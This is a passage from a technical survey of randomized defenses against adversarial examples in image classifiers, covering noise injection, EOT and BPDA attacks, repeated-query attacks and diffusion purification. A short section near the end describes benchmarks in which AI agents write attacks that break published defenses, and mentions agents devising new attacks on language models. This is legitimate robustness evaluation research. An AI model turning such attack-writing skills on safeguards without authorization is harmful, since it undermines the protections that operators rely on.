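Some published comparisons of these methods are unreliable. In a table on network size, Jeddi and colleagues give the same result, 54.62 ± 0.06, for both Learn2Perturb and Adv-BNN on three different networks, which is almost certainly a copying error.

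Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, requires no training at all. It sets random activations to zero in a finished network, which may or may not have had adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the procedure. For each layer, the method makes r random draws, in which activation hⱼ has the probability

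pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ |hₖ|

Stochastic activation pruning keeps every activation drawn at least once and divides it by its chance of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, where pⱼ is its chance of being picked on each draw and r is the number of draws. This division keeps each activation's average unchanged. For example, with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest has p = 0.4, survives 87% of the time and becomes 4.6 when it does. The smallest has p = 0.1, survives 34% of the time and becomes 2.9. A related method, defensive dropout, drops each activation with the same probability, and *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) notes that it does so in training as well.

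In *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) used a better attack to reduce the accuracy of a network defended by activation pruning to 0.1%.

### A better function or a confused attack?

Noise could raise the measured accuracy in two ways. Training with noise might produce a function whose errors lie further from the images. Or noise at prediction time might give PGD a poor gradient estimate, so the attack misses errors that are still there. The first explanation can't apply to activation pruning, which never changes the weights. For the other methods, a simple test is to switch off the noise in the trained network and attack it again.

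Rakin and colleagues did this for PNI on seven networks. The table gives accuracy under seven-step PGD:

| Network | Adversarial training alone | PNI, noise on | PNI, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
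| ResNet-20, twice as wide | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

On the ResNet-20, PNI's net gain of 6.8 points combines a loss of 7.5 points from the change in training with a gain of 14.3 from the noise at prediction time. With the noise off, only the ResNet-56 did better than plain adversarial training, by 1.5 points. The ResNet-20's clean accuracy was slightly higher with the noise off, at 85.5%, so the loss is not because a network trained with noise works badly in general without it.

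The training procedure may explain why the underlying function got worse. PNI generates its adversarial training examples with the noise on. If the noise weakens PGD, the network learns from weaker examples, which usually leads to higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as happened here. The learned noise settled at a useful level only when the training attack ran with the noise on. When Rakin and colleagues left the noise out while generating the examples, α collapsed in nearly every layer and rose to 5.856 in one.

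The noise-off test alone can't show whether noise at prediction time confuses the attack or gives real protection. It could protect because a noisy network is a different classifier from the same network without noise, and an altered image that fools one may not fool the other. To distinguish the two explanations, the attacker has to average the gradient over many noise draws, which Rakin and colleagues did not do. They argued that the gain was real because PNI passed the usual checks for gradient masking and remained more accurate than adversarial training even after 100 PGD steps. But when *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* tested PNI on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, accuracy fell from 60.60% under ordinary PGD to 44.50% with averaged gradients, compared with 50.94% for the same network without noise. Clean accuracy was again higher with PNI, at 82.02%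 compared with 78.12%. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that PNI's noise confused the attack rather than giving real protection.

The case is less clear for the later methods. Learn2Perturb reached 56.06% on a ResNet-18 under ordinary PGD and 53.34% when Jeddi and colleagues averaged over 80 draws, both well above the 43.9% for adversarial training. The results for coloured noise look weaker. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD falls to about 33% as the number of steps grows. They also tested adversarial examples built on a separately trained coloured-noise network, which don't depend on gradients from the noisy target. Adversarial training alone kept 58.8% on these, compared with 54.6% for PNI and 54.1% for coloured noise. That comparison slightly favours plain adversarial training, because the examples probably transfer best to networks like the one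 they were built on.

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) uses no adversarial training. It adds noise just before the final layer and trains the network to align that noise with the layer's weights, where it affects the scores most. For two classes, the paper proves that if an attack can shift the noiseless score by at most Δ, and the noise gives the score a standard deviation of s, then the attack raises the chance of an error by at most Δ/(s√(2π)).

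The theorem is correct, but it limits the gap between clean and robust accuracy, not the number of errors under attack. Suppose the score is 2 above the decision threshold and the attack lowers it by 1. With s = 1, the attack raises the chance of an error from 2% to 16%. With s = 4, it raises it from 31% to 40%. The gap is smaller with s = 4, but the classifier makes more errors, with or without the attack. More noise helps only if training also moves the scores further from the threshold.

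On CIFAR-10, Eustratiadis and colleagues report 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% under PGD at 8/255, even with gradients averaged over 50 draws of the noise. Their own results give good reason to doubt the 71.4% figure. The Square attack, which uses only the model's output scores, cut accuracy to 49.0% at the same budget. Under a stronger PGD attack with 100 restarts, accuracy fell only from 73.2% to 69.7% as the budget grew from 1/255 to 16/255. Both results are signs of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues had ruled out masking partly by comparing PGD with attacks that change only one to five pixels, a much weaker check than Square.

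*Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (2024) adds noise to the neurons that matter least and reports 69.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is only about four points below the RobustBench record, but the result means little unless the attack averaged over the noise.

### Noise from the hardware

Some hardware produces noise without any extra computation. Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing a current through it, so small random errors enter every result. If the chip is also used for prediction, the network stays random and has the same testing problem as PNI.

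Omidi and colleagues avoided this by confining the errors to training. They lowered the voltage of a consumer graphics card, the RTX 3090, from 1.031 volts to 0.806 or 0.837, the lowest levels at which training still finished reliably. They kept the clock speed the same. At low voltage, transistors switch more slowly, so some results are not ready when the next step needs them.

The researchers repeated a multiplication a billion times at low voltage and compared the bits with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the wrong bits were in the part of the number that holds its fine digits, rather than in the exponent, which sets its size. A trained network was about as accurate at low voltage as at normal voltage, so the individual errors were too small to affect its predictions.

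For the main experiment, they trained three networks (LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3) on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They used ordinary and adversarial training at both normal and low voltage, with the same random seeds and starting weights. They then tested all the networks at normal voltage against 100-step PGD from Torchattacks. In every comparison, the network trained at low voltage kept more of its accuracy, and the advantage grew with the attack budget. The advantage was smallest for MobileNetV3, the deepest network, perhaps because its many layers absorb small errors.

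Since these networks are deterministic when attacked, random gradients cannot explain the gain. But PGD was the only attack tested, so other forms of gradient masking remain possible, such as probabilities that round to 0 and 1. Tiny arithmetic differences can also make two training runs diverge even from the same seed. Separating the effect of the voltage from this variation would take many pairs of runs.

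The energy saving is easier to believe. Omidi and colleagues report that power fell by 38.8% at 0.806 volts and by 33.9% at 0.837 volts. These figures almost exactly match the rule that a chip's switching power varies with the square of its voltage, so they were probably calculated rather than measured at the card.

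## What happens when the attacker allows for the noise?

PGD and most other library attacks assume that the gradient at a given image is always the same. If a model draws fresh noise for every prediction, each step of the attack follows the gradient for a single draw, and the next step may undo part of its progress. An attacker who knows about the noise can average the gradient over many draws, and this averaging has removed most of the apparent robustness of many random defences.

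### Expectation over transformation

Let r be one draw of the noise, wherever in the network it enters, and L(x, r) the loss for that draw. The attacker can't know which draw the model will use next, so the sensible goal is to raise the average loss, E[L(x, r)]. The distribution of the noise does not depend on x, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(x, r)] = E[∇ₓL(x, r)] ≈ (1/K) Σ ∇ₓL(x, rₖ)

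The sum runs over K independent draws. This is EOT, and the rest of PGD stays as it was.

To see how many draws the attacker needs, write g for the true average gradient, gₖ for the gradient of draw k, and V for the average squared distance between a single gₖ and g. The expected squared error of the estimate is

E‖(1/K) Σ (gₖ − g)‖² = (1/K²) · K · V = V/K

The square of the summed errors consists of K squared errors, which average V each, and products of errors from different draws, which average zero because the draws are independent. The squared sum therefore averages KV, so the average over K draws has a typical error of √(V/K). Halving that error takes four times as many forward and backward passes.

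An L-infinity attack uses only the sign of each entry. Suppose one entry of the true gradient is 0.5, and single draws vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution:

| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of the wrong sign | Net progress per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.22 | 1.3% | 97% |

Net progress is the share of steps in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction. AutoAttack's version for random models uses 20 draws, which is plenty when the true entry is 0.5. But if the true entry is 0.05, 20 draws still give the wrong sign 41% of the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020) says 10 to 30 draws are usual and argues that this can be too few for a fair test, because the real target is the classifier's average over all the noise.

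Some random defences also contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. For these, the attacker adds BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces that step with a smooth, nearly equivalent function in the backward pass only. If the step returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker then computes the network's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that using the substitute in both passes worked far worse or not at all. BPDA also tends to need more iterations, since each gradient is slightly wrong.

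### The defences of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of them completely and the seventh partly. Three of the broken defences used random draws at prediction time.

The first, by Xie and colleagues, resized each ImageNet photograph to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. Xie and colleagues had attacked it with a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy on the images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". A few dozen random draws per step estimate the average well if the gradients don't vary too much, because V/K doesn't depend on the number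 of possible patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0.0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), even though Athalye, Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten.

Guo and colleagues had proposed several ways of processing an image before classification. One dropped random pixels and filled the gaps smoothly, and another rebuilt the image from small patches of clean photographs. Both are random and neither has a useful gradient, so the attack combined EOT with BPDA. The strongest version's accuracy was above 60% in the original tests and 0% under this attack.

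The third was stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues had tested only with single-step attacks. Averaging over ten draws per step cut its accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. But Dhillon and Carlini later found that the 2018 reimplementation had weakened the defence by mistake, and that the averaging attack did not work on a correct version. They cut that version's accuracy to 0.1% with a new use of BPDA.

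### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from major conferences using only known techniques, and got lower accuracy than the designers had reported on every one. The designers' own attacks usually fell short because they were copied from attacks that had worked on an earlier defence.

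Mixup inference shows how an attacker's averaging can go wrong. The defence blends each image with each of 15 random images that the network assigns to other classes, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and averages the scores. To attack it, its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each run fails because of a noisy gradient, averaging the results is unlikely to do much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through all 15 blends at every step, drawing new images each time.

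ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers had tested it with BPDA and tried to account for the randomness by restarting the attack. Restarting doesn't help if each step of every run still relies on a single random draw. Averaging over 40 draws per step cut the accuracy of the ordinary version from 35% to 15%. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the random processing and attacked the network by itself, they could not get its accuracy below 10%. Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the network slightly more robust.

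In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) similarly tested the Bayesian network of Liu and colleagues, which draws new weights for every run. He used STL-10, another dataset with ten classes of images, and compared the defence with an adversarially trained ordinary network whose settings he had tuned himself.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy with better averaging | Comparable network without the noise |
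|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup inference | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Adv-BNN | 0.035 | 37.6% | 30.3% | 30.6% |
| Adv-BNN | 0.07 | 21.1% | 8.6% | 10.8% |

In every row, most or all of the advantage over the comparable network disappears. ME-Net made adversarial training worse, probably because its random processing kept the attack used in training from finding strong examples. PNI seems to have the same problem.

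Adv-BNN may still have an advantage in clean accuracy, which was 59.9% compared with 53.9% for the ordinary network, with almost the same robust accuracy at the smaller budget. Zimmermann also retrained it with averaged gradients in the training attack. This raised its robust accuracy to 31.2% and 13.4% at the two budgets, 0.6 and 2.6 points above ordinary adversarial training, but lowered its clean accuracy to 53.2%. He doubts that this lead in robust accuracy is more than an effect of tuning.

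An attack that averages over the noise can still fail if it has the wrong goal. One of the 13 defences is a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it as an attack if the winning class's lead over the other classes shrinks a lot. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at 8/255, and PGD with EOT did little better against it. PGD pushes the wrong class's lead as high as it can, so the lead has unusually far to fall when noise is added. Attacks that look for the smallest change have the opposite problem, because their images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise often changes the label.

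Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. The detector caught only 17% of the altered images. When they also averaged over the noise while matching the scores, the detector caught none, and the classifier got every image wrong.

### Can more steps replace averaging?

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether the attacks of 2018 and 2020 had needed EOT at all. They reran the published code with one draw per step, but with different numbers of steps and sometimes smaller ones:

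| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The row for activation pruning may reflect the faulty 2018 reimplementation. The other rows suggest that these defences had too little randomness to stop even ordinary PGD. In the earlier example, a single-draw attack had the wrong sign 31% of the time but still made 38% of the normal progress. If the steps are small, the image barely changes between steps, so successive steps average out the noise at almost the same point. With large steps, the attack jumps around the allowed region before the errors can cancel.

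Averaging gradients over several noise draws can help the attacker when the noise is strong. Gao and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks that classify images with added Gaussian noise, and they required the attack to produce a particular wrong label. At σ = 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, although both computed 1,000 gradients. At σ = 0.25, a longer attack without averaging already did well.

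Adv-BNN does not fit easily with the view that extra steps are usually enough. Zimmermann found that running either attack beyond 150 steps brought no further gain, yet averaging lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points. His step size may have been too large for the errors to cancel. A tester should try both extra steps and averaging, since a defence must withstand both to pass.

### Training a network to ignore its own noise

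Gao and colleagues also identified a more basic problem with adding noise or random transformations to the input. The network has to train on the noise to stay accurate, but a network that ignores the noise perfectly is the same classifier as before, so an attacker can treat it as if the noise weren't there.

The proof uses a simple classification task. Each input x is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1. The classes are equally common, so the best classifier answers with the sign of x. An attacker may move x by up to ε. Before classification, the defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the inputs as well as spreading them out.

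Without retraining, the shift pushes many inputs of class −1 over the boundary. Retraining moves the boundary by 1 to compensate. Finally, the defence takes a majority vote over many draws, and with enough votes the noise cancels and the original classifier returns. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
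|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the value in the last column. This value rises when noise is added and falls back as the classifier learns to ignore the noise. They prove that in this setting the protection strictly decreases as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the noise.

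The defence looks even worse in the third column, where robust accuracy in the usual sense is lower with noise than without it until the vote removes the noise's effect. The noise seems to protect the classifier because the noisy classifier already gets many of the inputs wrong that the attacker would have made it misclassify. Weight-covariance alignment had a similar weakness, since its theorem limited the drop in accuracy rather than the number of errors.

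Experiments on real networks agree with the theory. BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, protected a network that had not been trained on them, but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, but the attack's success rate also rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, forcing a particular wrong label was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

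This argument doesn't rule out every benefit of noise. Training on noisy images can move the decision boundary, as Gaussian augmentation does, and that benefit remains when the noise is switched off. The proof covers only a one-dimensional task and noise added before the classifier, not random weights. Gao and colleagues accept that random processing can hinder an attacker with few queries and, separately, that it is useful for proving robustness. They suggest that better defences would use randomness to choose between different ways of solving the task, such as separate frequency bands in speech, so a change that fools one doesn't fool the rest.

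### Trying again

The attacks described so far look for an image that fools the model on most draws of the noise. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly only needs one that fools the model occasionally. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, 22 tries produce at least one success about 90% of the time.

An attacker can submit the same input repeatedly until the noise makes the model answer wrongly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker doesn't need gradients or scores, only a way to tell when the answer is wrong.

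One of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had this problem even without an attack. This defence, a generative classifier, uses random draws to score each class by how well it can reconstruct the image under that class. The scores varied so much that it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At those rates, submitting the same clean image 22 times would produce at least one error 68% to 90% of the time. More draws per prediction would fix this but take more computation.

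If an attack has an average success rate of 10%, retrying may not help. If each try has a 10% chance of working on every image, 22 tries will succeed on about 90% of images. But if the attack always works on one image in ten and never on the others, retrying leaves the success rate at 10%. Testers therefore need to record how often the attack succeeds on each image, as well as the average.

Voting over many noisy copies brings a classifier closer to the second case. Suppose there are two classes and each noisy copy gets the right label with probability 0.7. The right label then fails to win a majority of 100 votes only about once in 45,000 predictions. But if the probability is 0.51, it fails nearly half the time. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping them into votes. Even with 100 copies per vote, a standard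 setting, accuracy kept falling as the number of tries grew.

Their remedy is to use the same noise for every prediction. The computer generates random numbers from a starting value, the seed. Resetting the seed before each prediction makes the model deterministic, so the attacker gains nothing by retrying. The attacker may know the seed, and therefore the noise. The question is how much robustness the model loses.

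When the defence took a vote over five or more noisy copies, PGD was about equally successful against fixed and fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the protection came from combining predictions for several noisy copies of the image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. A second defence, which adds noise and then adjusts the image with an energy-based model, also gave nearly identical results with fixed and fresh noise.

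The third case supports their conclusion less well. DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a separate network, had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two seeds and 67% with one seed. The 21-point drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that randomness contributes nothing. Some of the drop may come from the attack, because changing the noise at every step makes PGD's gradients less reliable. If so, 67% is closer to the model's real robustness than 88%.

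A fixed seed also makes testing easier, because every standard attack works as intended and a tester can add a brute-force check. Lucas and colleagues take a slice of one to six dimensions through the space around an image, test a grid of points in it, and compare the errors they find with those PGD finds there. On an undefended network, one run of PGD found 92% of the images known to be vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On k-winners-take-all, a deterministic defence with a jagged loss, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%.

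Retries matter more in some applications than in others. Someone uploading pictures to a content filter can try hundreds of times, while a forged ballot goes through the scanner once. Lucas and colleagues assume that queries take little effort and carry no risk. A system that blocks users after a few suspicious inputs limits N, the number of attempts, so randomness weakens the defence less.

### When a random classifier can win

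There is also a theoretical case for randomness. In 2020, Rafael Pinot and colleagues treated attack and defence as a game and showed that, under mild conditions, for any deterministic classifier there is a random one that beats it. Their version of the game penalises the attacker for changing an input.

A small example shows why mixing networks can help. Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat in two ways, a and b. Network A is wrong only after change a, and network B only after change b. Either network alone has a robust accuracy of 0% on this picture, because the attacker knows which change to use. If the defender picks a network by coin toss after the attacker has chosen a change, either change fails half the time, and robust accuracy is 50%. This figure holds only if the toss comes after the attacker's choice and the attacker gets a single try. With ten tries and a new toss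 each time, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time.

The coin toss beats the two original networks, but not every deterministic classifier. In 2023, Lucas Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two classes, every random classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Their proof uses the probability h(x) that the random classifier answers "cat". For any cut-off α between 0 and 1, they define a deterministic classifier that answers "cat" when h(x) is above α.

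If the attacker can push h no lower than 0.6 for a picture of a cat, the random classifier is right 60% of the time. Only the deterministic classifiers with a cut-off below 0.6 are right, so 60% of the cut-offs give the right answer. The same holds for dogs, with the directions reversed. The random classifier's robust accuracy is therefore the average over all the cut-offs, so at least one cut-off must do at least as well as the random classifier.

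In the example with two networks, a cut-off below 0.5 means answering "cat" if either network does. This rule resists both changes to the cat picture, but it may do badly on dogs. If an attacker can likewise change each dog picture so that one network answers "cat", the rule gets every attacked dog wrong and scores 50% overall, the same as the coin toss.

The two results are compatible. Randomness can improve on a limited set of already trained networks, but with two classes it can't beat the best of all possible deterministic classifiers. The deterministic counterpart may be hard to use, since calculating h(x) exactly means averaging over all the noise. In practice, a designer would approximate it with many runs, much as a vote over noisy copies does.

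### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. AI agents can automate attacks differently, by reading each defence's code and writing an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of real-world defences and 87% of exercise-style ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the paper, broke 30% and 79%.

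An earlier version of the paper, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes the test in more detail. The real-world set has 51 implementations from 46 research papers, and the exercises are 24 defences that teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the agent's altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

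That version used older models, and the best of them on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. Most of its failures came before the attack itself. It got 31 defences to classify images in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a working one-step attack on 13. It failed on some randomised defences because its version's output differed from the original's and it did not realise that its version was correct. Outdated software was another obstacle, as none of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

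These scores are weak evidence about current agents, which are much better at working with large and messy programs. *Claudini* (March 2026) reported that agents given a library of existing attacks on language models had devised new ones that outperformed all 30-plus earlier methods.

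## Does it help to add noise and then filter it out?

Noise added to the input normally has to stay weak, because noise strong enough to hide an attacker's change also hides the object. A defence can use stronger noise if it cleans the image afterwards. A filter or an image-generating network removes both the noise and the attacker's change, so the classifier receives something close to the original picture.

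The noise doesn't really hide the perturbation, though. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.74. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.18 moves it farther, about 10, but that movement is spread over 3,072 dimensions. Along the attacker's direction, the noise typically moves the image by only 0.18, so the perturbation is still nearly ten standard deviations long. Any protection therefore has to come from the filter or the classifier.

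### Gaussian noise and a bilateral filter

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. A neighbour's weight is

w = exp(−d²/2σₛ²) · exp(−c²/2σᵣ²)

where d is its distance from the pixel, c is the difference in colour, and σₛ and σᵣ set how fast the weight falls with each. With σᵣ = 0.1, a colour difference of 0.05 multiplies the weight by 0.88, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.000004. The filter therefore smooths flat areas but leaves edges sharp.

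Stalder and colleagues add noise with σ of about 0.18, then run this filter 10 to 100 times, during both training and prediction. Ten passes take 3.6 million arithmetic operations per image, compared with 10.5 billion for a mid-sized network.

Their argument for combining noise and filtering is geometric. Suppose the altered images that fool the network fill a fixed volume around the original. A filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, so an attack survives filtering only if this region reaches close to the original. For a fixed volume, the shape that reaches furthest inwards is a thin thread. Noise pushes the altered image in a random direction, which easily knocks it out of a thread, so an attack survives noise only if the region is thick and round. An attack that survives both needs a region that is thick and also close to the original, which takes more volume.

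This is a useful picture but a poor quantitative model. It assumes a filter that leaves clean images unchanged, but the real filter lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.0%. It also counts only errors within the attacker's budget. Noise with a length of 9.9 moves nearly every image far outside a region with a radius of 1.74, so in this model noise alone should stop almost every attack, but it didn't in the experiments.

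The table gives results for a small CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial examples except in the last row. The plain attack uses APGD with 10 steps and one noise draw per step. The averaging attack uses PGD with 50 steps and two noise draws per step.

| Defence | Clean | Plain L-infinity attack | Averaging attack (EOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
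| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The filter does almost nothing alone, but it raises the noise defence's accuracy by 11 points under the plain attack and by 7 under the averaging attack. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, as Stalder and colleagues had predicted. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did nearly as well as the combination. The averaging attack halves the noise defence's accuracy even though it averages over only two draws. Adversarial training loses much less. It has no randomness to average, so the attack's extra steps could explain its loss.

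Stalder and colleagues also added noise and filtering to large adversarially trained networks. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers give its depth and width:

| Network | AutoAttack, no noise or filter | AutoAttack, noise and filter | EOT AutoAttack, noise and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
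| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The defence's 74.32% under standard AutoAttack is above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached with a deterministic network, but its 73.00% is below it. The lower figure is fairer because standard AutoAttack isn't designed for random models. The defence needed only about 35% of the deterministic network's training computation, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 90.12% compared with 93.68%.

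Stalder and colleagues themselves suspect that the filter masks gradients. Their defence had an unusually large advantage at budgets above 8/255, which disappeared under TABPDA, an attack they designed for it. TABPDA leaves out the noise and works on the filtered image, which they describe as the average output of the noisy defence. This isn't quite right, because the weights of a bilateral filter depend on the pixel values, so filtering the average image doesn't give the average of the filtered images. Some advantage remained under TABPDA, and they conclude that a substantial part of the gain is real.

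An independent reproduction found a smaller benefit. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, retrained the WRN-28-4 with noise and filtering and measured 59.40% accuracy under AutoAttack with 20 draws per step, about one point above the 58.28% for the same type of network without noise or filter. The training code and test images differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the true benefit for this network is closer to one point than to nine.

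### Restoring the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Purification uses it to repair an image. The defence first mixes the image x with Gaussian noise ε,

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where α is between 0 and 1 and a lower value means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. This needs no adversarial training, but it is slow. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, measured 5.5 to 17 seconds per ImageNet photograph for DiffPure, the best-known version.

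The amount of noise is a compromise between robustness and clean accuracy. When *ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, increasing the added noise from 100 to 150 steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

Those robust accuracies are far below the original claim, which *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives as 70.64% for DiffPure under AutoAttack. The difference comes mainly from how the gradient was computed. Backpropagation through dozens of denoising steps takes too much memory because it has to store the intermediate results of every step. The original evaluation instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. This method is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors.

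Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so they backpropagated through a shortened version and used the resulting gradient to attack the full defence. Their PGD attack ran for 200 steps with 20 draws per step on 512 CIFAR-10 images, at 8/255:

| Attack on DiffPure | Accuracy |
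|---|---|
| PGD with BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD, shortened process | 46.84% |

BPDA had been the standard attack on purification, but it is the weakest one here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this to BPDA's usual assumption that purification leaves the input unchanged. That is nearly right for blurring or JPEG compression, but a diffusion model alters even clean images considerably, so BPDA computes the wrong gradient.

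*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports higher accuracy under Square than under AutoAttack and presents this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. But Square is normally weaker than a good gradient attack, so this result can't show that the gradient attack was good. An attack using moderately inaccurate gradients may still beat Square while missing many adversarial examples.

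In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further faults in the code that later researchers had used to compute exact gradients. Rounding made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Some versions of purification steer the denoising with the original input, and existing code left this steering out of the gradient. Most tests also averaged over too few draws. Kassis and colleagues corrected these faults and used up to 128 draws per step.

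They report that robustness then fell below 17.19%, but this figure isn't comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%. Under the 17.19% figure, an attack succeeds if any one of several purifications of the image leads to a wrong label, which is the right measure when the attacker can resubmit the same image. If the attacker can't, a single purification per image gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of average robustness.

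Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the failure. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attack that backpropagates through it can steer its output. Purification therefore isn't guaranteed to return only natural-looking images, even though the diffusion model has learned what those look like. Their theorem is stated as if the attacker changes the denoiser's parameters, when the weights stay fixed and only the input changes. The attacker can still fool the denoiser as well as the classifier, so this doesn't affect the practical conclusion.

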